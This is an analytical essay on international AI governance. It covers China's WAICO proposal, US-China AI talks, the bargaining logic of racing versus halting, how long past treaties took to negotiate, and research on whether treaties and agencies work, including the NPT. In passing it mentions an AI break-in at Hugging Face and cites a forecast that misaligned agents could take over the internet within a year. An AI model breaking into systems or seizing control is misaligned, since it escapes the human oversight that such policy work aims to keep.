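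A Council of all members makes WAICO's decisions, and two-thirds of them must attend for it to meet. It is supposed to decide by consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority of members present and voting is enough. No country has a veto. With 29 members, a meeting would need 20 of them, and 14 votes could carry a decision (Magliveras says 13, but that is less than two-thirds of 20). Under the formal rules, China could therefore lose a vote. It may have more influence through money. Members' dues will follow a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, but WAICO can also accept contributions from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council approves.

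Only three states have to ratify the agreement for it to take effect. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported, making China the first member to do so. Magliveras worries that an organisation with three members would hardly be multilateral. If only two of them came to a meeting, those two could decide everything by agreeing.

The low threshold also suggests that WAICO is meant more for sharing technology and training officials than for limiting dangerous AI. The IAEA's founders made sure it could not begin without most of the leading nuclear countries, because an agency without them would have had little to inspect. WAICO can begin without any particular country, even the United States, though limits on dangerous AI would achieve much less without the country that has most of the computing power.

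Jianyun Huang, a legal researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, has proposed a stronger WAICO in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), with binding safety standards and the power to monitor compliance. States would first agree on a framework and add obligations later through protocols. Members could do this if they wanted to, but China's willingness to join an organisation that restricts nobody is little evidence that it would accept limits on itself.

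### What Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI

The US and Chinese governments have been talking about AI directly, with modest results. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* notes that little further cooperation followed. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Officials held the first dialogue in September, as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

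On 24 September, just before Xi's visit to the White House, Trump wrote that both countries opposed guardrails and that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). The visit still produced the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the promised channel for AI incidents, though the channel was unfinished in November. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that month that it would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026).

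After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). That is quite a change in eight weeks, though so far only in tone. On the same day, Trump spoke against global AI rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

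The most specific result is the understanding about military AI, and even that is vague. In AsiaOne's account, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that picks out and attacks a single truck by itself would break the first rule but probably not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because a weapon that waits for a human to press a button looks the same from outside as one that doesn't.

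The two sides may want different things from the talks. In an earlier round, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated AI as one of several subjects that could help stabilise the relationship, while the American side was more concerned with managing particular risks. The dispute over chips could also disrupt the talks. Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

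### What brings a leading power in

A country that is ahead has less to gain from stopping than one that is behind. Suppose the winner of a race between two countries gains 10 and the loser gains nothing, while a joint halt is worth 6 to each. If they are equally likely to win, each expects 5 from racing and would rather halt. If one has an 80 percent chance of winning, it expects 8 from racing and refuses to halt, even though halting would give the two countries more in total.

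Giving the leader better terms can make such a deal work. If the halt gave the leader 8.5 and the other country 3.5, both would do better than by racing, since the country behind expects only 2 from a race. The Non-Proliferation Treaty worked somewhat like this, by letting the countries that already had the bomb keep it. In AI, the United States might keep the larger share of permitted computing power while China got chips or lower tariffs. But China has more power to refuse than the small states that signed the treaty, and Salib argues that it would never accept permanent second place. Terms that narrowed the gap over time might be easier for China to accept and harder for Washington.

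The harder problem is that both countries may think they are winning. If each puts its own chance at 70 percent, each wants at least 7, but a halt is worth only 12 in total, less than the 14 they want between them. American officials sound confident. Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in building its own AI chips. Groves was just as confident that the Soviets were many years from a bomb, and he was wrong. Better shared evidence of each country's capabilities could therefore help even without any other agreement, although a government that learned it was further ahead than it had thought might become less willing to make a deal.

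A danger that frightens both sides makes racing less attractive, even to the leader. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. The following June they agreed on a hotline between Washington and Moscow, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The arms race continued through underground tests. Public alarm about radioactive fallout had been growing for years, and the crisis gave both leaders another reason to agree. They also chose a limit that each could check from outside the other's territory, since instruments in other countries could detect explosions in the air.

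Fear alone doesn't make powerful states accept limits. Hiroshima frightened many people, but the Soviet Union responded by building a bomb faster. By the end of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, both governments had been in danger and both had nuclear weapons, so neither was asking the other to stay defenceless. The AI break-in at Hugging Face hasn't had a comparable effect, perhaps because it hurt nobody and happened to a company. The channel for AI incidents is closer to the hotline than to the test ban, because it could keep a malfunction from being mistaken for an attack but doesn't limit what either country builds.

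The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty also began as deals among a few powers and then opened to every country. Stimson had wanted to start that way in September 1945. He thought the Soviets would not take seriously an offer from a large group that included many small nations, so he wanted Truman to approach Moscow directly, with Britain's support. Truman went through the UN instead. Nobody knows whether Stimson's approach would have worked with Stalin, but the later record is evidence in its favour.

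If two countries draft a deal first, some of the countries left out will refuse to join. France and China rejected the test ban and kept testing bombs in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. This was tolerable because their tests did not undo the reduction in fallout. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing could also begin without other countries, but it would need more members as dangerous models became cheaper to train. Those countries could then ask for something in return for joining, probably the access to AI that WAICO already promises them.

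## How quickly international bodies can be built

Even governments that want an agreement need time to write it, approve it at home and set up whatever body it creates. The table gives three dates for each of nine agreements. The "serious proposal" date is when a government or international body put forward a plan that led fairly directly to the final text.

| Agreement | Serious proposal | Text signed or adopted | Entry into force | Proposal to text | Text to force |
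|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO (civil aviation) | 11 Sept 1944, US invitation | 7 Dec 1944 | 4 Apr 1947 | 3 months | 2 years 4 months |
| Maritime organisation (now the IMO) | 30 Oct 1946, a council of shipping nations recommends it | 6 Mar 1948 | 17 Mar 1958 | 1 year 4 months | 10 years |
| IAEA | 8 Dec 1953, Eisenhower's speech | 26 Oct 1956 | 29 July 1957 | 2 years 11 months | 9 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 18 Apr 1984, US draft treaty | 13 Jan 1993 | 29 Apr 1997 | 8 years 9 months | 4 years 4 months |
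| Montreal Protocol | 22 Mar 1985, states ask for a protocol on CFCs | 16 Sept 1987 | 1 Jan 1989 | 2 years 6 months | 1 year 4 months |
| Convention on notifying nuclear accidents | 5 May 1986, G7 statement | 26 Sept 1986 | 27 Oct 1986 | 5 months | 1 month |
| High Seas Treaty | 17 Nov 2004, UN sets up a working group | 20 Sept 2023 | 17 Jan 2026 | 18 years 10 months | 2 years 4 months |
| Pandemic Agreement | 30 Mar 2021, joint call by national leaders | 20 May 2025, not yet open for signature | Not yet | 4 years 2 months | |
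| WAICO | 26 July 2025, Chinese proposal | 16 July 2026 | Needs three ratifications, and China's was the first | Just under 1 year | |

The median time from proposal to text is two and a half years. The seven agreements that have taken effect did so a median of three years and nine months after they were proposed. Only the convention on nuclear accidents took effect within a year.

These nine were not chosen at random. All of them reached an agreed text, so the list leaves out failures such as the inspection protocol for biological weapons and probably makes new agreements look quicker than they usually are. The starting dates are also debatable. Counting the chemical weapons ban from 1972, when the Soviet Union and its allies presented a draft, would add twelve years. Counting the High Seas Treaty from 2015, when the UN General Assembly decided to develop a binding treaty, would take off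 more than ten.

Systematic research is of limited help here. *Delayed Ratification* (2013), by the political scientists Yoram Haftel and Alexander Thompson, found that domestic legal and political constraints on governments tend to delay the ratification of investment treaties between pairs of countries. This finding is useful for the last column of the table, but it doesn't show how long 190 countries need to negotiate a text.

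### Five weeks in Chicago

The Second World War produced much better aircraft and a large network of air routes, but governments hadn't agreed on who could fly where in peacetime. The United States consulted other governments one by one, and ICAO's *Invitation of the United States of America to the Conference* records that these talks had found substantial agreement before the invitations to Chicago went out. Of the 55 invited states, only the Soviet Union stayed away, and it did not join ICAO until 1970.

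The conference opened on 1 November 1944 with four drafts ready, according to ICAO. Australia and New Zealand wanted an international body to own and run the main long-distance airlines, but a committee soon rejected the idea. Britain and Canada wanted an authority that could allocate routes and regulate fares and the number of flights, though Britain would have given it more discretion than Canada. The United States wanted a body limited to technical matters and advice. When open meetings made no progress, the American, British and Canadian delegations negotiated privately for eight days and returned with a partial joint draft.

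The American and British governments still couldn't agree on when an airline could pick up passengers at stops along the way. Suppose an American airliner flies from New York to Cairo through London. If it can sell its empty seats in London, it takes customers from British airlines flying to Cairo. Both governments accepted the need for some limit, but no formula satisfied them both.

The delegates therefore left the economic questions out of the main convention. A separate agreement covered the rights to fly over a country and to refuel there, and 36 states had accepted it by mid-1947. A more ambitious agreement, which included the right to pick up passengers along the way, never had more than 17 members, and the United States soon left it. Most countries instead exchanged routes through two-country agreements, using a standard form the conference had drafted. Fifty-two states signed the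 main convention on 7 December, and the conference also produced 188 pages of draft technical rules on matters such as air traffic control.

The organisers expected ratification to take up to three years, so they also wrote the *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation* (1944), which set up a provisional organisation with advisory powers. The US government accepted it in February 1945. The full *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944) had to go through the Senate, which approved it only in July 1946. According to ICAO, the provisional organisation's council of 21 states had been meeting continuously in Montreal since June 1945. The permanent organisation took over when the convention came into force in April 1947.

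### Five months after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing in public until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. On 5 May the leaders of the G7 countries called for an agreement requiring governments to report such accidents, and on 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an early-warning system.

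Government experts met at the IAEA for about four weeks in July and August and drafted two conventions, one on notification and one on emergency assistance. The IAEA's members adopted both at a special session in September. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) needed the consent of only three states to take effect. Three consented on the day it opened for signature, and it took effect thirty days later.

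The experts could build on the IAEA's voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents, published in January 1985, when governments had little interest in a binding rule. After Chernobyl, much of the work was turning these guidelines into obligations.

The new duty was also narrow. If an accident might spread dangerous radiation to another country, the government must promptly report what happened, when and where. The convention has no inspectors or penalties, and a government can play down an accident because it is the first to judge the severity. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. Governments gave up very little, and each gained a better chance of hearing about the next accident in time to protect its people. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties.

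### Two decades for the high seas

Nearly two-thirds of the ocean lies outside any country's waters. Separate bodies dealt with fishing, shipping and seabed mining there, but none could protect marine life as a whole. In 2004 the UN General Assembly set up a working group, which held nine sessions between 2006 and 2015, according to the United Nations. A preparatory committee met four times over the next two years, and a treaty conference began in 2018. Delegates first negotiated a full draft in August 2019, nearly fifteen years after the General Assembly created the working group.

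In 2011 the working group agreed to treat four subjects as a single package: protected areas, environmental impact assessments, help for poorer countries, and genetic resources. Genetic resources were the hardest to settle. Poorer countries thought that a company that turned an enzyme from a deep-sea microbe into a profitable drug should share the profits, because they saw the high seas as the common heritage of humankind. Several richer countries preferred the old principle that anyone may use the high seas freely. The treaty includes both principles.

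Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 20 February* (2023) also describes more ordinary problems. Governments kept replacing their delegates over the many years of talks, and the new ones repeated old arguments. Large delegations had a different specialist for each part of the treaty, while small ones had to follow everything. Delegates also spent a long time making sure the treaty wouldn't weaken existing bodies such as regional fishing organisations. The pandemic then delayed the fourth session from the first half of 2020 to March 2022.

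Another session failed in August 2022. Delegates settled the text in March 2023, after about 36 hours of almost continuous closed talks, but left the details of profit-sharing for later. Until the members decide those details, each developed country will pay half the amount of its contribution to the treaty's budget into a special fund, in addition to the contribution itself.

States adopted the treaty by consensus in June 2023. It received its sixtieth ratification in September 2025 and took effect 120 days later (High Seas Alliance, *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*). Membership reached 100 in September 2026 (High Seas Alliance, *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties*, 2026). The members will hold their first conference in January 2027 (High Seas Alliance, *BBNJ COP1 Events*), more than 22 years after the General Assembly set up the working group.

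### Why the times differ so much

The biggest difference between the faster and slower negotiations is probably how much the negotiators tried to settle. In Chicago they could not agree on routes and fares, so they dropped those subjects. The negotiators who met after Chernobyl asked for little more than information. The high seas negotiators had agreed in advance to settle all the subjects together, so the section on help for poorer countries, which they finished first, had to wait for a deal on genetic resources.

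Urgency also affected how quickly governments acted. Airlines wanted to start flying as soon as the war ended, and Europeans were still checking their milk for radiation in the summer of 1986. Damage to the deep ocean has been gradual, and few voters have seen it, so most governments could postpone the High Seas Treaty for another year with little complaint at home.

Formal treaties may also be less likely to win support today than when ICAO was founded, as Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) says. The evidence in the table is mixed. The 1948 maritime convention took ten years to come into effect, while WAICO's founders needed less than a year to agree on a text in 2026. But the Chicago conference had 54 delegations, most of them from wartime allies or friendly neutrals, and a UN conference now has more than three times as many.

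### What holds governments up

When a treaty requires consensus, states that prefer the status quo can delay it by holding out. Governments began work on a treaty against plastic pollution in 2022 and gave themselves two years, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). Four years later, they are still divided. About 100 countries want the treaty to deal with the growth of plastic production, and the European Union won't accept one that covers only waste. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on production.

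The chair of the talks, Julio Cordano, has written a guide to possible compromises, including wording that would leave production out of the treaty. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reports that environmental groups are furious and that the industry considers the guide a positive step. Negotiations resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

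A vote could break a deadlock over a treaty, but the states that lose the vote might not join. In 1996 India blocked a nuclear test ban treaty in a negotiating body that worked by consensus, so other governments took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. The treaty still isn't in force, because it requires ratification by 44 named states, including India, which hasn't ratified it.

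A signed treaty can wait years for ratification if parliaments are busy or powerful industries object. The maritime convention needed 21 ratifications, seven of them from countries with large merchant fleets. Several shipping nations ratified late or with conditions because they worried that the organisation would interfere in their business. The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, more than four years after the United States signed it and five days before it took effect.

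The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 (WHO), but left one annex for later. The annex will set the terms on which countries share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens, and what they get in return. Under the agreement, participating drug companies would make 20 percent of their vaccines, medicines and tests available to WHO in a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. Countries that share a new virus want to be sure that companies will supply these products.

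Buder (2026) explains the dispute in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*. More than 80 states want standard contracts that, from the start, bind anyone who uses the samples or data. The European Union and other industrialised countries fear that this would slow research, burden small companies and lead some researchers to avoid the system. African countries propose that the country providing a pathogen keep control of the samples and raw data, whereas the EU wants to build on existing laboratories and databases.

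In May 2026 governments gave themselves another year to finish the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex. When talks resumed in September, nearly all the regional groups that spoke at the opening raised contracts (Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that a few delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. In November governments again promised to finish by May 2027 (WHO (2026), in *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

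A shortage of experts can slow negotiations. Writing rules on virus samples requires people who understand both laboratories and contract law, and many health ministries have none to spare. In September the negotiators were still arranging to hear from laboratories and asking for background papers on databases. The shortage would probably be worse for AI, since so many of the experts work for AI companies.

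**Disagreement about the risk slows negotiations.** Instruments across Europe detected radiation from Chernobyl, which made it hard to deny that nuclear accidents cross borders. Plastics negotiators agree that plastic pollutes the sea, but they disagree about whether the cause is too much production or too little waste collection. People still disagree about whether the worst dangers of AI are real. More evidence can help, but not when a government's position rests on its economic interests.

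### Ways to save time, and what they cost

**Provisional application** lets states carry out an agreement before it formally takes effect. It gave aviation a working organisation 22 months earlier than it would otherwise have had one. The High Seas Treaty also allowed it, although one delegation wanted to delete the clause because it thought states had abused similar ones. The main drawback is that a government can take on obligations, some of them expensive, before its parliament has approved them. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos under an energy treaty that Russia had applied provisionally but never ratified. Provisional application can also last for decades, as it did for 47 years with the GATT trade agreement.

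**A low ratification threshold** lets a treaty take effect quickly. The convention on nuclear accidents needed only three states, and so will WAICO. This suits an agreement to share information, since even a few members benefit. A low threshold works much less well for limits on dangerous work, because the first members would have to limit their own work while their rivals carried on. A higher threshold protects them from that but takes longer to reach.

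**A framework treaty with later protocols** lets governments agree on principles first and add obligations when they are ready. States agreed on the Montreal Protocol two and a half years after they signed a general convention on the ozone layer. But a framework without protocols may do very little, and governments can point to it as proof that they have acted.

The Pandemic Agreement left its hardest part to a later annex without getting this benefit. States can't sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, so the finished provisions on preventing outbreaks are delayed too. Separating the two would have been quicker, but it would have given richer countries most of what they wanted while poorer ones were still waiting for a promise of vaccines. The delay therefore protects the poorer countries' bargaining power.

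**Rules that bind states unless they object** can be updated without ratifying each change. ICAO's council adopts technical standards this way, and a country that can't comply must notify the organisation. ICAO now has more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices. Governments adopted a similar procedure for ship safety in 1974, after amendments to the previous convention had failed to take effect because too few countries formally accepted them.

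Two recent WHO measures show how much time this can save. In June 2024, WHO members amended their existing health regulations, partly to improve the response to pandemics. The changes took effect for most countries fifteen months later, in September 2025, while the separate Pandemic Agreement may not open for signature until 2027. But any state could reject the amendments, and the United States did. Parliaments also have less chance to examine rules adopted this way. States will accept this more readily for technical standards, such as those for runway lights, than for limits on their most valuable industry.

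Preparing texts before a crisis takes little work compared with the time it can save. The IAEA's unpopular guidelines of 1985 became a convention within months of Chernobyl, and drafts prepared before the Chicago conference helped it finish in five weeks. But staff may spend years on texts nobody uses, or prepare for the wrong accident. Whoever writes the first draft also has an advantage, which in Chicago went mainly to the United States, Britain and Canada.

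### The pace of AI and the one-year target

The UN's scientific panel estimates that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. If that continues, it will double six to eleven times in three years and nine months, the median time from proposal to entry into force. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. But even one year at that rate would make the tasks three to eight times longer, so an agreement that described today's models in detail could be out of date by the time governments signed it. Putting the tests and thresholds in an annex that members can change quickly would help, provided the members trust whoever proposes the changes.

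Guterres's target gives governments until November 2027. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he suggested they could start with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight. He leaves office at the end of December, and governments had not yet chosen his successor when he spoke. Governments also had no draft to work from. Magliveras wrote after the WAICO signing that the UN's existing AI initiatives could not produce binding rules, and that nobody at the UN was discussing a treaty.

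Three of the nine agreements had a text within a year of the serious proposal. Of these, Chicago left out the economic questions, the nuclear accident convention is mainly about providing information, and WAICO doesn't restrict its members. A year is therefore probably enough to agree on a duty to report serious AI incidents or on common methods of testing models, but very unlikely to be enough for binding limits with inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has both, took thirteen years from the American draft to entry into force. Guterres asked for a "framework", which could also be a political declaration. Governments could approve a declaration in a day, but it wouldn't be binding.

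Governments could just about create a binding duty to report incidents by the deadline if they combined several of these methods. The United States and China could draft it by spring, starting from the incident channel they have already promised each other. Other countries could comment when the UN Dialogue meets in May. The General Assembly could open the text for signature in September, and states could apply it provisionally from the day they signed. Each step has a precedent, but the first step depends on two governments that have so far agreed on very little about AI.

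Limits strict enough to prevent a disaster would probably come too late if the most worrying forecasts are right. In September Amodei estimated that it would take six to twelve months for misaligned agents to become capable of taking over the internet. Of the nine agreements, only the one on nuclear accidents went from proposal to entry into force that fast, and it followed a disaster.

About as much time has passed since the Hugging Face break-in as governments took to write that convention after Chernobyl. So far they have produced the voluntary Paris Call and plans for an incident channel between the United States and China.

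## Whether treaties and agencies achieve their aims

A treaty can take effect quickly and still change nothing. Researchers have tried to measure how often treaties and organisations achieve what their founders wanted. The results are mostly discouraging, but they are hard to interpret because states choose which treaties to join.

### What 224 studies found

The broadest review so far appeared in 2022. Steven Hoffman, a professor of law and global health at York University in Canada, and his colleagues searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records (Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*). They found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, and the final analysis covered 53 treaties (Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*). More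 than 250,000 treaties exist, and researchers probably study the famous ones most.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, counts a treaty as successful if a measurable outcome moved in the direction its drafters intended. Trade and finance treaties consistently succeeded. On average, treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effect. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child did worst, since countries that joined it had more child labour afterwards and no better health. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and then face few consequences for ignoring them. Across 71 papers on the World Trade Organization, the average estimate of its effect on trade is also positive, though it varies by sector and by how rich the trading partners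 are.

A treaty may have a real effect that studies fail to detect. To compare studies of tariffs with studies of torture, Hoffman's team converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a trade treaty raises trade by 1 percent, and data on thousands of pairs of countries reduce the standard error to 0.25 percentage points. The z-statistic is 4, well above the 2 or so researchers usually look for. A security treaty that prevents a fifth of all wars would do far more good, but wars are rare, so the standard error might be 15 percentage points and the z-statistic only 1.3. Some of the gap in z-statistics between trade and security treaties may therefore come from the amount of data.

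The team also compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Enforcement meant that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, it was the only feature associated with better results. Trade and finance treaties worked equally well without it. The researchers planned the comparison in advance, in the published protocol *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so they probably didn't single out enforcement just because it fit the data.

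Treaties negotiated by a few countries tended to do better than those negotiated in very large forums. Studies found the largest effects around the time of signing, smaller ones after ratification and none from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations may change how governments behave. But a government may also sign a treaty because it has already decided to change its policy, in which case studies would credit the treaty with a change it didn't cause.

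### Why good compliance can mislead

In the early 1990s, several scholars pointed out that states usually comply with their treaties even when nobody punishes violations. They concluded that enforcement was mostly unnecessary and that help and discussion worked better. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses less without making more mistakes because it has switched to easier music.

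They therefore wanted to know a treaty's "depth", or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. The only punishment is for the other country to suspend its own cuts. Suspending them for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut. Even a permanent suspension can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 percent, because a country would gain more from cheating once than from all future cooperation. The numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but deeper agreements generally need stronger penalties.

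Arms control offers some evidence that states comply more often when a treaty requires little of them. The first US-Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, in 1972, froze land-based launchers at roughly the level both sides already planned. The second, in 1979, would have let their nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70 percent by 1985. These limits were easy to meet. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more and had many more violations. Two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons, though the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser were each 20 percent larger than announced. Downs and colleagues even doubted the effect of the Montreal Protocol, because most of the early cuts in CFCs came before states ratified it.

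A hypothetical example with 100 countries and two treaties on laboratory safety shows how badly a simple comparison can go wrong. Members of the first treaty only promise to be careful, while under the second, experts visit members' laboratories and fix any hazards.

| | Promise to be careful | Expert repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins | 60 countries with few risky laboratories | 20 countries with the worst laboratories |
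| Members' chance of a serious accident in ten years, without the treaty | 2% | 50% |
| Members' chance with the treaty | 2% | 30% |
| Outsiders' chance | 30% | 10% |
| Countries spared an accident, on average | 0 | 4 |

The promise had no effect, and the repairs prevented an accident in each of four countries. But a researcher who compared members with non-members would conclude that the promise reduced the risk by 93 percent and that the repairs tripled it.

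Comparing the same countries before and after they join a treaty can show its effect, but not when they join because their plans have already changed. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. In a before-and-after comparison, its disarmament would look like an effect of the treaty, although the government had already decided on it.

*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) points out, however, that a treaty can attract the states most willing to comply and still restrain them. The promise in the example would have done both if it had lowered its members' risk from 2 percent to 1.

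The finding on enforcement has the same problem. Governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, which would make penalties look more useful than they are. They may also add penalties to the hardest agreements, which would have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

### Organisations that survive and organisations that work

The political scientist Julia Gray studied organisations instead of treaties. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) covers 70 that tried to promote free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. For each year, Gray estimated how much trade to expect among the members from factors such as the size of their economies, the distance between them and whether they shared a language. Gray counted an organisation as alive if it met that year and its members traded at least that much, and as a "zombie" if it still operated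 but its members traded less. About 52 percent were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead.

These categories depend heavily on trade, which members might have carried on without the organisation. They also leave out other kinds of work. The West African organisation ECOWAS did little to free trade, but it intervened in Liberia's civil war and built what many consider the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa. In a later brief for the United Nations University, Gray instead compares an organisation's meetings and activities with those in its own past.

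Organisations were more often alive if their staff could make policy without constant interference from governments, and if their headquarters were in a city where skilled people wanted to live. Gray measured a city's appeal by the extra pay the US State Department offers for hardship postings. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM has its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana. Guyana was fairly well off by regional standards when governments chose it, but it later became more violent and much poorer than its neighbours, and the secretariat had trouble filling its senior posts. Both links are only correlations, and in one of Gray's tests the link between staff autonomy and avoiding zombie status was weak enough to be due to chance.

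*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2018) tracks 561 organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39 percent) no longer existed, and these had lasted 23 years on average. However, other organisations replaced or absorbed 101 of the 218, as the United Nations replaced the League of Nations, so the end of an organisation doesn't always mean that states stopped cooperating.

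Global organisations survived better than regional ones, and those with many members survived better than those with few. But successful organisations attract members, so size may be partly a result of success. Other things being equal, a technical or scientific body was about 40 percent less likely to cease to exist in a given year than an economic one. A security body was about 80 percent more likely than an economic one to close without a successor. The First World War and its aftermath ended only two of the 19 existing technical bodies, but both of the security bodies.

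An AI agency that set technical standards would probably outlast one that restricted what armies could do, but this may be because standards rarely threaten powerful states' interests. The telegraph union, which was not expected to prevent wars, survived both world wars.

An international organisation can survive the departure of a large member. According to the political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, some withdrawals hasten an organisation's death, while the exit of a region's dominant power can lead to reform. Either outcome is possible for the bodies that the United States left in 2026.

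### Did the nuclear regime work?

Four countries had nuclear weapons when President Kennedy warned about their spread in 1963. Nine do today, well short of the 15 to 25 he feared. Supporters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA often cite this difference, but Kennedy was describing a danger he wanted to prevent, not making a careful forecast. Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, notes that later warnings of rapid nuclear spread also took little account of research on why countries had given up nuclear weapons.

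The pace at which countries have built nuclear weapons is a little more informative. Six countries, including Israel, had probably built a bomb by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, or about one every four years since 1945. Four more have done so since: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. The pace has therefore slowed to about one every fourteen years, even though many more countries now have the money and skills to build a bomb.

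No country is known to have built a nuclear bomb while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was under IAEA inspection. India and Pakistan never joined, South Africa joined after building its bombs, and North Korea withdrew three years before its first test. This record is consistent with the treaty restraining its members, but also with the countries that wanted a bomb staying out or leaving.

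Statistical studies haven't settled whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits the spread of nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 studies linked membership to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no clear link. So few countries have built a bomb that reclassifying one or two of them can change a study's result.

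The most careful attempt is by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, who matched treaty members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for a member. Hidden differences between the two groups would have to be quite large to reverse the result. But the most important difference is how much a government wants the bomb, and governments have good reason to hide that.

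Individual cases provide a little evidence. Besides dealing with the North Korean and Iraqi programmes, inspectors confirmed that Libya had given up its secret programme after 2003. They largely missed a reactor in Syria, which Israel bombed in 2007. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* argues that the regime has at least made it harder to build a bomb and easier to stop a country from building one. It also points out that if inspections deter governments from ever starting a programme, there is nothing to observe.

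Other explanations could account for much of the restraint:

- **Alliances.** The United States promised to defend countries such as West Germany and Japan, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons work. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the superpowers worked together to restrain their allies. But the treaty outlasted the Cold War, and France, China, Argentina and Brazil joined after it ended.
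- **Lack of need.** Brazil's navy minister in the early 1980s, whom Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, quote, said: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." Brazil was not yet a member, so the treaty can't explain that view. Still, the navy was secretly enriching uranium in those years, officially for submarines, which is a reason not to rely too much on what ministers say.
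- **Cost.** Dozens of countries could afford a bomb, so the price alone doesn't explain why so few have one. Sanctions and export controls add to the cost, though, and the treaty helped governments justify both.
- **Norms.** Once nearly every country had renounced the bomb, building one brought suspicion more than prestige. This seems plausible, but it is very hard to separate from the fear of sanctions.

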